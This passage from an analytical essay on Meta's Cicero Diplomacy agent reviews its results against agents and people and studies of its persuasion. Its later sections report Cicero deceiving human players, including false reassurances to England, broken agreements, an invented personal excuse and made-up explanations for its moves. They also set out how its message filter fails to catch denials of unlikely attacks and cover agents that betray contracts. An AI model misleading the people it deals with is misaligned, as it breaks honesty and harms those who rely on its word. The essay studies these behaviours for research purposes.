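| Imitation, each player separately | 47% | 53% |
| Imitation, all players jointly | 52% | 48% |
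| Self-play, all players jointly | 54% | 46% |

The six imitation players gained five points by coordinating, and self-play added two more. The lone planner still won almost half the points when one policy coordinated all six opponents' orders, so training a better policy did not make up for the lack of search during the game.

### More messages, more points

In the games with messages, an agent that cannot write them is at a large disadvantage against imitation agents. Diplodocus-High, which had finished first in the no-press tournament with people, is such an agent. Against six imitation agents, it scored only 11.3%, less than an imitation agent would have scored in its place.

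The results for agents that write different amounts follow the same pattern:

| Single agent among six imitation agents | Silent | Usual number of messages | About four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 1.1% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| Cicero | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.4% |

Sending more messages raised the imitation agent's score to 23.6%, almost as much as giving it a planner with a value function from human games, which raised it to 25.8%. These two scores alone don't show which agent planned well and which sent more messages.

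The content of the messages made no visible difference to the scores. Without its nonsense classifiers, Cicero scored 35.8%, compared with 32.0% for the standard version. Without intents or any filters, it scored 35.5%, and a talkative version without either scored 52.0%. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, but all three versions scored higher than the standard one. The changes that experts had found to improve Cicero's messages appear useless or slightly harmful here. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that removing them lets more messages through, and they found an almost perfect correlation between an agent's score against this group and the number of messages it sent.

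The imitation agent treats frequent messages as a sign of friendship, the same kind of error it made with the convoy agreement that never existed. A developer who used these games to tune Cicero's dialogue would have removed the filters and had Cicero send as many messages as possible, including nonsensical ones. The researchers warn that such games may be an unreliable test of changes to dialogue.

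Differences in the number of messages do not account for the benefit of planning. Cicero scores far more than the imitation agent in every column of the table. The silent column gives the cleanest comparison because neither agent sends messages, and there the imitation agent scores 1.1% and Cicero 13.7%. Among six Ciceros, quadrupling an imitation agent's messages raised its score only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

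### How Ciceros respond to talk

Cicero itself gains little from writing more to other Ciceros. The version that wrote more scored 15.7% ± 1.2% against six standard ones, which is not clearly different from the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give.

Yet conversation had some value in these games. A Cicero that sent no messages and ignored incoming ones when it planned scored 10.5% ± 1.0% among six Ciceros, which is 3.8 points, or about a quarter, below an equal share. The test removed speaking and listening together, so the loss could come from either. Among imitation agents, a silent Cicero that still listened scored 13.7%, and one that neither spoke nor listened scored 10.8%. This suggests that listening has some value by itself, although the difference is less than two standard errors.

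Wongkamjan and colleagues examined the content of the messages more directly in 180 games between Ciceros. In each game, three randomly chosen players could send messages and the other four were silent. In 60 games the three wrote normally, in another 60 only their messages about game actions got through, and in the last 60 their messages were replaced with random ones from old human games. Each random message matched the original's sending power, receiving power and game year, but usually had nothing to do with the position.

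The kind of message had no statistically significant effect on how many supply centres a player held at the end of the game. Messages about game actions had the highest estimated effect, 0.2 centres more than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's results.

Their data do not rule out a modest benefit from meaningful messages. The experiment could not exclude a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be substantial because the average player holds just under five. It also differed from the test in which one Cicero was cut off from all conversation. That agent faced six others that could make deals with each other and leave it out. In the 180 games, most players were silent, and the main comparison was between useful messages and random ones.

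In both experiments, better messages did little to change the result when the listeners were Ciceros. Other evidence suggests that Ciceros are hard to persuade. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games that mixed Ciceros with people and counted how often a player adopted a suggested move it had not originally planned. Suggestions from one Cicero to another succeeded only 7.0% of the time.

### Why these games cannot measure persuasion

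In the simulated games, planning improved the choice of orders both with and without messages, against weak and strong opponents, and with either kind of value function. The size of the benefit against people is less certain, because people make different mistakes from imitation agents and do not share Cicero's value function.

Neither kind of opponent is a good substitute for people when testing persuasion. Imitation agents help whoever writes the most, even if the messages make no sense, while Ciceros respond little to extra messages and their planner does not account for long-term trust. A person might ignore ten friendly notes and then change plans because of one good argument, or refuse to cooperate after a message that contradicts an earlier one. An agent could therefore become much better at handling people without scoring any higher in these tests, or score higher despite having become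 worse at it.

The direct test would be to have people play against a version of Cicero without intents, or one that cannot talk, and see how its score changes. MetaAI_Official said on Reddit that the team tried neither with people because they expected such an agent to frustrate the other players, who would then probably stop cooperating with it and quickly recognise it as a machine. That prediction is reasonable, but the team therefore did not measure how much intents add to Cicero's score against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a smaller experiment of 5 to 10 games in which Cicero could send people only information about moves, to see whether it would keep winning at the same rate.

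## How Cicero fared against people

Cicero played 40 games of full-press Diplomacy against people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The games were part of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where each round of negotiation lasted five minutes so that a game fitted into two hours. Cicero met 82 different opponents, six at a time, and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

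Cicero's average score of 25.8% determines its opponents' average of 12.4%, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the other six players share the remaining 74.2%. Cicero scored more than twice as much as its opponents on average, but 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

### A place in the top 10%

Meta AI summed up the league by placing Cicero in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues list every participant's average score, and Cicero's rank depends on who counts:

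| Participants counted | Number, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th |
| Those with more than one game | 46 | 4th |
| Those with at least five games | 19 | 2nd |

Cicero ranked tenth out of 83, just outside the top 10%. But six of the nine people above it had played only one game, which is a poor measure of skill. The best of those six scored 49%, while 13 other people who played once scored zero. Leaving out one-game players is therefore reasonable, and it removes many more low scores than high ones.

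Luck also affects Cicero's own average. In the simulated games against imitation agents, its score had a standard error of 1.7 points over 280 games. If results against people vary as much from game to game, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero's average of 25.8% would then be roughly 2.6 standard errors above an equal share, so it was very probably better than the average player in this league.

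Cicero's exact rank is much less certain. Among people with at least five games, only one did better than Cicero, averaging 35.1% over 11 games, and the next person below Cicero averaged 24.5% over six. By the same estimate, the standard errors of these two averages are about 9 and 12 points, so either person could be stronger or weaker than Cicero.

Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league. Each participant could play up to six games, and the ranking used the average of their best three. This rule favours participants who play more games, because their worst results don't count. Only six participants played five games or more.

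### What "human-level" means here

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's performance "strong human-level". The league results support this insofar as Cicero did clearly better than a typical participant. They do not establish that Cicero was as good as the best players in the world, who may not have taken part. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official described the field as a mix of new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. A participant in the same discussion, a self-described weak player who had outscored Cicero in two games out of three, thought that none of the very best players had entered, with a partial exception for some people who had helped to test and design Cicero.

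The five-minute limit on negotiation also favored Cicero. A person had little time to hold six conversations and work out orders for every unit, while Cicero could write to several players at once. The time pressure also made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable, since people who are typing fast contradict themselves as well. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations, in which players discuss their plans in more detail, to be harder for an agent like Cicero.

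The fixed end date is more contentious. The blogger Zvi argued that stopping every game in 1908 helped Cicero. A shorter game leaves less time for a broken agreement to cause trouble, which should suit an agent that does not plan for long-term trust. One of Cicero's developers replied in the comments that the early end had probably hurt it, because it handles endgames well, and that Diplodocus had won a no-press tournament without a fixed end date. Both effects are plausible, but all the league games ended in 1908, so their results cannot show which was larger.

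The website notifies its users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents which games had an AI in them. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several people had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed they were playing with an AI. In a chat after one game, a player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts, but the other players did not pursue it. After the experiment, the researchers told the players about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

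Meta did not enter an agent that played by imitation alone, so we can't tell from the league results how much of Cicero's 25.8% score came from planning and how much from imitation. An imitation agent might have scored 5% or 15% in the same seats. It is unlikely to have scored close to Cicero, given how much planning helped in the simulated games, but no games with people confirm this.

### How conversation changed the orders

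The league games do contain some evidence about what Cicero gained from talking. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often players in these games supported each other's units. They also worked out the orders Cicero would have given each turn before receiving any messages, and the orders Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have given in the same positions. All the figures are averages per game.

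| Orders | Supports for other players' units | Those that support a move | Effective supports, given or received | Coordinated supports, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero after talking | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero at the start of the turn | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

A support is effective if it changes the result of the turn, and coordinated if it backs a move that the other player actually makes. Diplodocus-High would have supported other players' units more often than anyone else, but its supports were seldom coordinated.

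Talking raised Cicero's coordinated supports from 2.1 per game in its start-of-turn orders to 2.6 in its final orders. Human players had 3.5, even though Cicero usually ended with a higher score, and so with more units that could give or receive support. The researchers do not report margins of error for these counts, but the ranking is the same for effective supports.

The comparison probably leaves out part of what Cicero's messages achieved. The first two rows seem to differ only in Cicero's orders, with everyone else's kept as they were actually given. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans from the start to enter Bohemia and persuades Italy to support the move. Italy's support then counts in both rows, although Cicero would not have received it without asking. The rise from 2.1 to 2.6 measures the effect of changes Cicero made to its own orders during the conversation, including those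 other players suggested.

### Two dozen games against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied Cicero's communication more closely in 24 games. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The games usually ended after 14 ten-minute turns and took about three hours, which adds up to more than 200 hours of human play. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game, and told them in advance that they would face a computer.

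A Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as a strong sign of superhuman strategy, but Ciceros occupied 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. Twenty wins are still hard to explain by luck, with a probability of roughly 1%. The average number of supply centres at the end also favoured Cicero with every power:

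| Power | Human players | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when a power requires careful coordination, as Italy does with its mixture of armies and fleets. That does not explain why people did almost as badly with Turkey as with Austria, since Turkey also needs both armies and fleets. Some of the differences between powers may be due to chance, since people played France 14 times but England only five.

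These results also come from games with a different mix of players. In Meta's league, one Cicero faced six people who could all make deals with each other. In these games, a person typically faced four Ciceros, which share a value function and can forecast each other's orders well. A person who was good at persuasion had only one or two other people to use it on.

### Spotting the machine

During each game, people guessed which of their opponents were computers. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of computers a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were correct. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. People meeting Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero once they know that such agents exist.

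About two thirds of a person's opponents were Ciceros, which makes the figures less impressive. If the score measures how well people identified the Ciceros, tossing a coin for each opponent would give about 0.57, and calling every opponent a computer would give about 0.8. People's guesses clearly changed as the game went on, but the average alone isn't enough to tell how much of the change came from recognizing Ciceros. In a survey after the games, 29% of the 42 responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs", and 33% disagreed.

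The two studies are compatible. People in the league had no particular reason to look for a machine, and they had half as much time per turn as people in the other study.

### Measuring promises and persuasion

To check whether players keep their promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues first had to establish what the players had promised. They used *abstract meaning representation*, a notation that records who does what to whom, whatever the wording. For example, "I'll go to Sweden" and "Sweden it is, then" can both be recorded as the same move by the same fleet. The researchers used their 8,878 utterances from earlier games, annotated in this notation, to train a program that translates new messages into it.

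The translation is difficult because players leave out whatever the map makes obvious. Only 598 of the annotated utterances contained complete information, while 3,868 lacked something, such as the type or position of a unit or what a player was agreeing to. An existing program scored 22.8 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators' work. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6.

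For each player and turn, the researchers then compared the orders planned before the negotiation, the moves discussed in messages and the final orders. People had to enter their planned orders before they could talk, and for Cicero the researchers used the intents it had computed. Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden and then attacks England in Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

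| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. But the program that detected broken commitments made many errors. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and considered 28 of them deceptive. The program had flagged 20 of those 28, along with 19 messages that the experts considered honest. Some of these errors came from short answers such as "Sure", which the program sometimes translated into moves that nobody had mentioned. If people gave such answers more often than Cicero did, the table exaggerates the difference between them.

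The method also treats an honest change of mind as a broken commitment, and it misses lies that don't involve a particular move. In one game, a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, without meaning to keep it, and there was no order to check the promise against. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

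### What people believed about each other

The players also labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false. They admitted to 318 lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. These were about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to people. The rates differ less than the totals because most of the players' messages went to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

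People also suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Even the senders' own labels are doubtful. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players had marked 75 as lies and experts judged 16 to be lies, but only three were in both groups. Some players had marked a promise as true and then changed their minds, while others had counted vague or evasive remarks as lies. These measurements therefore support the limited claim that people distrusted Cicero more than its record of broken commitments justified. They do not establish whether Cicero was honest, which depends partly on whether a broken promise counts as a lie.

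Persuasion is easier to detect. The program found 72% of all persuasion attempts, and about 81% of the cases it flagged were correct. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts succeeded with other people almost twice as often as Cicero's did. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the gap is about three standard errors.

This does not prove that Cicero argued badly. The players knew that computers were taking part, and someone who thinks a message comes from a machine may reject a suggestion they would have welcomed from a person. The definition of persuasion also puts Cicero at a disadvantage. Making a requested move does not count as persuasion if the recipient had planned it anyway, and Cicero generally asks for moves that its planner rates as fairly likely.

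The survey also suggests that many players did not enjoy talking to Cicero. About 52% of responses disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs, and 14% agreed. About 52% disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other players.

### Strategy or communication

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* accepts this conclusion and infers that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. Cicero's developers hold a similar but milder view. One of them, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, wrote in a reply to Zvi that expert players generally consider Cicero's tactics extremely strong and see more room for improvement in its dialogue.

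Counts of support orders from Meta's league show that the human players coordinated with each other more than Cicero did with them, yet they scored less than half as much. Better cooperation therefore cannot explain Cicero's lead. Its choice of orders is the more likely reason. The no-press results also support this, since Diplodocus-High averaged 27% against people without exchanging any messages.

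But the same counts are evidence that conversation contributed something. Cicero's orders fitted other people's plans better after it had talked to them, and its effective supports rose by about a third. A silent agent is at no disadvantage in no-press games, where nobody can talk, but in the league it would have faced six people who could arrange to attack it together. Cicero's ability to cooperate, even at about three quarters of the human level, may have allowed its better tactics to succeed.

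Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, calling Cicero's talk "garbage" that is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is hard to reconcile with his own group's measurements, in which fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages to people contained a broken commitment. Many messages contain no commitment, so a low rate does not make the conversation good, but it gives no sign that Cicero's promises were unrelated to its moves. The article also cites experiments in which restricting Cicero's messages hardly changed its score. All seven players in those games were Ciceros, so the results cannot establish how people would have treated a Cicero that said less.

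### Moves that surprised an expert

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and helped organise the league, describes in *AI Finds A Way* how the two agents behaved in games. His recollections include details that counts of centres and messages leave out, though they are not a controlled study.

Diplodocus often took risks that experienced players avoid. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mainly fleets and concentrated on taking Scandinavia, leaving its western border open to France. Most French players did not attack because they did not see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. In another game, it played England and gave up its entire homeland, without which a player cannot build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

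Diplodocus could also win a player's trust without words. When it played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria, it began by moving into one of his home centres, which people usually take as an act of war. Then it built two fleets, which are of little use against Austria's inland provinces, and repeatedly supported his units where they stood. These supports had no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra read them as an offer to cooperate. When he started to work with Diplodocus and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Consistent with his account, about half of the supports that Diplodocus-High would have given to other players in the league games were for units staying in place, compared with about three in ten among people.

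Zijlstra has since changed his no-press play. When attacked, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres first. He suspects that copying Diplodocus's German opening would also raise his average score, but he dislikes throwing away a game he could have done well in. *AI Finds A Way* attributes the difference to training, because reinforcement learning rewards a high average, while people often give more weight to the worst that could happen.

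He mostly noticed Cicero's silences. It ignored allies who had rejected its plans, and it often stopped writing to a player when it planned something that player would resent. According to Zijlstra, it had produced only honest messages about the plan, and the filter that checks a message's effect on Cicero's score had rejected all of them. But in the published description, that filter never rejects every candidate message, so other filters or the model that decides whether to write may have played a part.

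On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and claim that it had not seen the player's message in time to change its orders. Zijlstra assumes that it learned this from human games, where people say such things after a silence. Such an apology does not suggest a move, so it would not count as persuasion under Wongkamjan's measure, even if it kept an ally from changing sides.

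## Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, in a game where dishonesty is common. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, made a stronger claim in a tweet quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*: Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official also said that Cicero did not lie on purpose, but that it didn't always do what it had discussed with a player because its plans could change.

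Some commentators left out the qualification. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that Cicero never goes back on a deal, which Meta had not claimed, and suggested that opponents who knew this could exploit it. Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* reported that the designers had made Cicero totally honest. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, took Lewis's tweet to imply that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

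The developers had a practical reason to want an honest agent. In Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero, says that beginners see Diplomacy as a game about deception, while experienced players see it as a game about trust. The article reports that early versions of Cicero deceived people more and played badly, and that results improved after the researchers added filters, but it gives no scores. In the published simulations, removing the filters did no measurable harm, but the opponents in those games were poor at judging the messages they received.

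### Four ways to mislead another player

A player can announce orders it does not plan to give, break a promise after changing its plan, keep quiet about an attack, or invent facts about something other than its orders. Cicero's design treats these behaviors very differently.

Cicero's design helps prevent false announcements about its moves. The language model receives the orders that Cicero currently plans, and a filter rejects messages that make those orders less likely. This protection mostly covers the current turn. The orders the model receives for later turns come only from imitating human players, so a promise of support next spring describes what a person might do in Cicero's place. An offer of friendship may not correspond to any order.

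The filter has another weakness. It rejects a message only if the message lowers the estimated probability of Cicero's planned action by more than half a percentage point, so it works least well for the attacks that are hardest to predict. If the model gives a planned surprise attack a 3% chance and a reassuring message lowers this to 1%, the filter rejects the message. But if the model gave the attack only a 0.4% chance to begin with, the probability cannot fall by half a point, and even a flat denial gets through.

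Cicero's design doesn't prevent it from breaking promises. Suppose Cicero plays France and agrees with England to keep the English Channel empty. The message is true when Cicero sends it, because its current plan doesn't move a fleet there. Then Germany offers to help attack England, and Cicero makes a new plan that sends a fleet into the Channel. Cicero will submit the new orders, and no rule requires it to tell England.

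Making a promise can even give Cicero a reason to break it. If England trusts the agreement, it may send its fleet elsewhere. Cicero takes the conversation into account when it forecasts England's orders, so it now predicts a less well-defended coast, which makes an attack more valuable than it was before the promise. This would look like a trap to the person playing England, although Cicero never planned one.

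The filter that estimates each message's effect on Cicero's score makes Cicero more likely to keep quiet about its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who is about to choose rock should not say so. The messages the filter drops will usually be those that reveal a planned attack. But if Cicero plans to attack Germany, the same calculation also ranks a message that reassures Germany above a neutral one. This effect is limited because the filter removes only the lowest-scoring messages.

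*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of an agent that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponents. That description fits this filter poorly, because Cicero's developers added it deliberately and it works by forecasting the recipient's orders.

Cicero's invented facts come from its language model's imitation of people. Meta says Cicero can make small talk about almost anything a human player might discuss, but Cicero has information only about the game. Its servers once failed for ten minutes, and a player asked where it had been. According to *AI Deception*, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model's input includes the time since the last message, and a person might write such an excuse after a long gap. The developers' list of blocked words was supposed to stop claims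 about Cicero's personal life, so either the message was sent before the list existed or it contained none of the listed words.

Cicero's explanations of its own moves are no more reliable. In another game described in *AI Deception*, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Its planner had forecast Russia's orders and may have assigned a high probability to an attack. But the language model receives planned orders without the reasons for them, so it could only write an explanation that a person might give, which would be correct only by chance.

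### The price of a broken promise

Cicero's final choice of orders puts a number on how much a promise is worth to it. It maximises u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), the expected score plus a term that favours what people usually do, with λ at 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised England to withdraw a fleet, and the anchor policy, which takes the conversation into account, gives the withdrawal a probability of 0.9 and an attack 0.01. Cicero attacks only if

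u(attack) − u(withdrawal) > 0.003 · ln(0.9 / 0.01) = 0.003 · ln 90 ≈ 0.0135.

The attack therefore has to raise Cicero's expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points, which is a low threshold. In the earlier scoring example, the player with five centres would gain 4.6 points, going from 10.5% to 15.1%, by taking one from the player with six. If a failed attack didn't lower its score, a 30% chance of success would be enough for Cicero to break its word.

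The price rises slowly as the betrayal becomes more unusual:

| Anchor probability of the promised move | Anchor probability of the attack | Gain needed to break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.66 points |
| 90% | 1% | 1.35 points |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.04 points |
| 90% | 0.01% | 2.73 points |

Every tenfold drop in the attack's probability adds only 0.69 points to its penalty. The planner evaluates only about 35 actions, which gives some further protection against the rarest betrayals because they may not be included.

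The promise accounts for only part of the gain Cicero needs to prefer the attack. If the two players had not talked, the anchor policy might have given the withdrawal 50% and the attack 20%, and the required gain would have been 0.27 points. In that case the promise adds about 1.1 points. It adds less in situations where people on webDiplomacy often broke such promises, because the anchor policy then gives the attack a higher probability. The formula measures how unusual the attack would be among people who had had the same conversation.

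Cicero's planner mostly does not account for lost trust, the consequence of breaking a promise that matters most to experienced players. The value function can learn that attacking England tends to lead to a war with England, but its input does not include messages, so it cannot register whether the attack also broke a promise. MetaAI_Official explained that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys the trust they have built. The planner has no way to derive this, so any restraint Cicero shows comes from the anchor policy and the rules the researchers built in.

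With a higher λ, Cicero would need a larger gain to break a promise. At 0.03, the betrayal in the first example would need a gain of 13.5 points. But λ applies to every human habit, so Cicero would also copy more human mistakes. A separate penalty for broken promises would avoid this, but Cicero would have to keep a record of its promises, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that extracting promises from Diplomacy messages is difficult.

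### The case against Cicero

In their 2024 survey *AI Deception*, published in *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject Meta's claims that Cicero was honest. They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found what they describe as numerous examples of deception that the Cicero paper had not reported. In their view, a player makes an honest commitment only if it means the commitment when making it and keeps it afterwards, and they accuse Cicero of failing at both.

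Park and colleagues take their main examples from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say the deception helped it win, which is plausible, but one game is not enough to separate the effect of the lies from that of good tactics.

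Meta's explanation that Cicero changed its mind fits the broken demilitarised zone, but it fits the North Sea case less easily. As Park and colleagues point out, Cicero made its promise to England after it had agreed with Germany to attack, so it can't simply have meant to help England and then changed its plan. Cicero planned again after every message, so its plan could have switched back and forth, but it would be quite a coincidence if these changes produced the same sequence as a deliberate deception.

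The way the language model learned to write may be a better explanation. When it writes to England, its input includes Cicero's conversation with Germany. In the human games, many players presumably arranged an attack with one neighbour and then reassured the victim. If a player falsely promised a particular order, the labelling process was designed to label the message with the promised order. But a vague reassurance names no order, so the intent model, whose input also included the sender's other conversations, would probably have labelled it with the attack. From such examples, the dialogue model could learn to write reassuring messages when the plan is to attack, which the researchers were trying to avoid.

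If this is what happened, Cicero imitated the outward form of a human plot, but its planner, which looks at talk one turn at a time, never worked one out. Park and colleagues, who describe Cicero as "planning in advance to build a fake alliance", would then be crediting it with an ability it lacks. The person playing England was still misled in a way that suited Cicero. We could test the explanation by comparing each message with the intent Cicero had computed when it wrote the message, but Park and colleagues quote the messages without the intents.

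They also conclude from Cicero that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest. This is true only in a limited sense. Cicero's reinforcement learning involved no messages, so it cannot have discovered by trial and error that lying helps. The likely sources of its deception are imitation of people who lied, constant replanning, and a filter the researchers added to keep it from revealing its plans.

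Diplomacy allows lying, and everyone who plays it knows this. That is a good reason to think Cicero did its opponents no serious wrong by breaking promises, but it does not support Meta's claim that Cicero succeeded in such a game while being largely honest.

How often Cicero misled people matters more for that claim, but the transcripts are of limited use here because Park and colleagues report examples without a rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke commitments in just under 1% of its messages to people, which would be roughly one broken commitment in a game with 130 messages. One well-timed betrayal can decide a game of Diplomacy, so Cicero could be honest in nearly all its messages and still give its critics plenty of examples. The measurement would also miss a promise like the one about the North Sea, which depended on what someone else did.

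### Where the definitions part ways

For a 2020 study of lying in Diplomacy, Peskov and colleagues collected about 17,000 messages and used them to develop a model that detects lies. They told players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Cicero's current plan is the closest thing it has to knowledge of its own intentions, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero sent it is not a lie in this sense, even if Cicero breaks it a minute later.

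*AI Deception* defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition deliberately leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs or desires. It applies when a system's behaviour regularly leaves people with false beliefs and some goal other than accuracy, such as winning a game or imitating text, explains the pattern. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player may rely on the old agreement.

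| What Cicero does | Effect of the design | A lie by Peskov and colleagues' definition? | Deception by the definition in *AI Deception*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces orders it does not plan | Mostly prevents it | Possibly, if its plan counts as knowledge | Yes, if it happens regularly |
| Breaks a promise after replanning | Allows it | No | Yes, if it happens regularly |
| Keeps quiet about an attack | Encourages it | No | Yes, if the silence regularly leaves false beliefs |
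| Invents facts about itself | Blocks some topics | Doubtful, since it has no information either way | Yes, if it happens regularly |

Most of the disagreement between Meta and its critics is about the second row of the table. Meta's statements that Cicero does not "intentionally" lie or backstab refer to what Cicero planned when it wrote a message, while Park and colleagues are concerned with what happened to the people who believed the message.

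The broader definition suits the survey's purpose of assessing risks, because someone who loses money through a false promise is no better off if the program meant to keep it. But the survey also counts very different behaviour as deception, including bluffs by the poker program Pluribus and feints by AlphaStar, which sent troops to places it had no intention of attacking. A 2025 survey also called *AI Deception* bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. This definition also avoids the need to settle what an agent intends.

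The distinctions between the rows are more useful than a single verdict to someone who wants to make an agent like Cicero more honest. Better filters would help against false announcements but not against broken promises, since those messages are true when Cicero sends them. To address those, the agent would have to give more weight to its promises or tell the other player when its plan changes.

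There is no direct comparison between Cicero's lies and people's. People in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games marked about 4% of their own messages as lies, under a somewhat broader definition than Peskov and colleagues had used, but Cicero cannot label its messages this way. USC Viterbi reports that people were more deceptive than Cicero, which is probably right for deliberate lies. Nobody has counted all the false beliefs that Cicero and people caused, including those that resulted from silence.

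### What happens when breaking agreements pays

Whether Cicero would remain restrained after more training is a separate question. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens when artificial players can profit from breaking agreements. Their agents negotiated contracts for the next turn instead of talking in English. A contract was either a peace, in which neither player would attack the other, or a complete list of orders for both. Agents that could make these contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate.

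Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break contracts. The Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, then looks for its own best action, even if that breaks the contract. It won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

The Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for the slightest advantage. Cicero chooses its orders in a similar way, but its forecast allows for the partner breaking the agreement, and its anchor policy slightly penalizes breaking its own word.

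Two kinds of defensive agents proved effective. One stopped making agreements with any player that had broken a contract with it. The other, called a Sanctioning Agent, punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing actions to maximise

V(own) − V(offender),

where V is a player's estimated probability of winning. It would accept a loss of one percentage point if that cost the offender more than one. When most players in a game were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

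The researchers next built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until a betrayal would gain it enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. The tuned agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, and 99.7% of its contracts that specified every order. In games where it broke a peace contract, it first did so on turn 82 on average, and those games averaged 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents.

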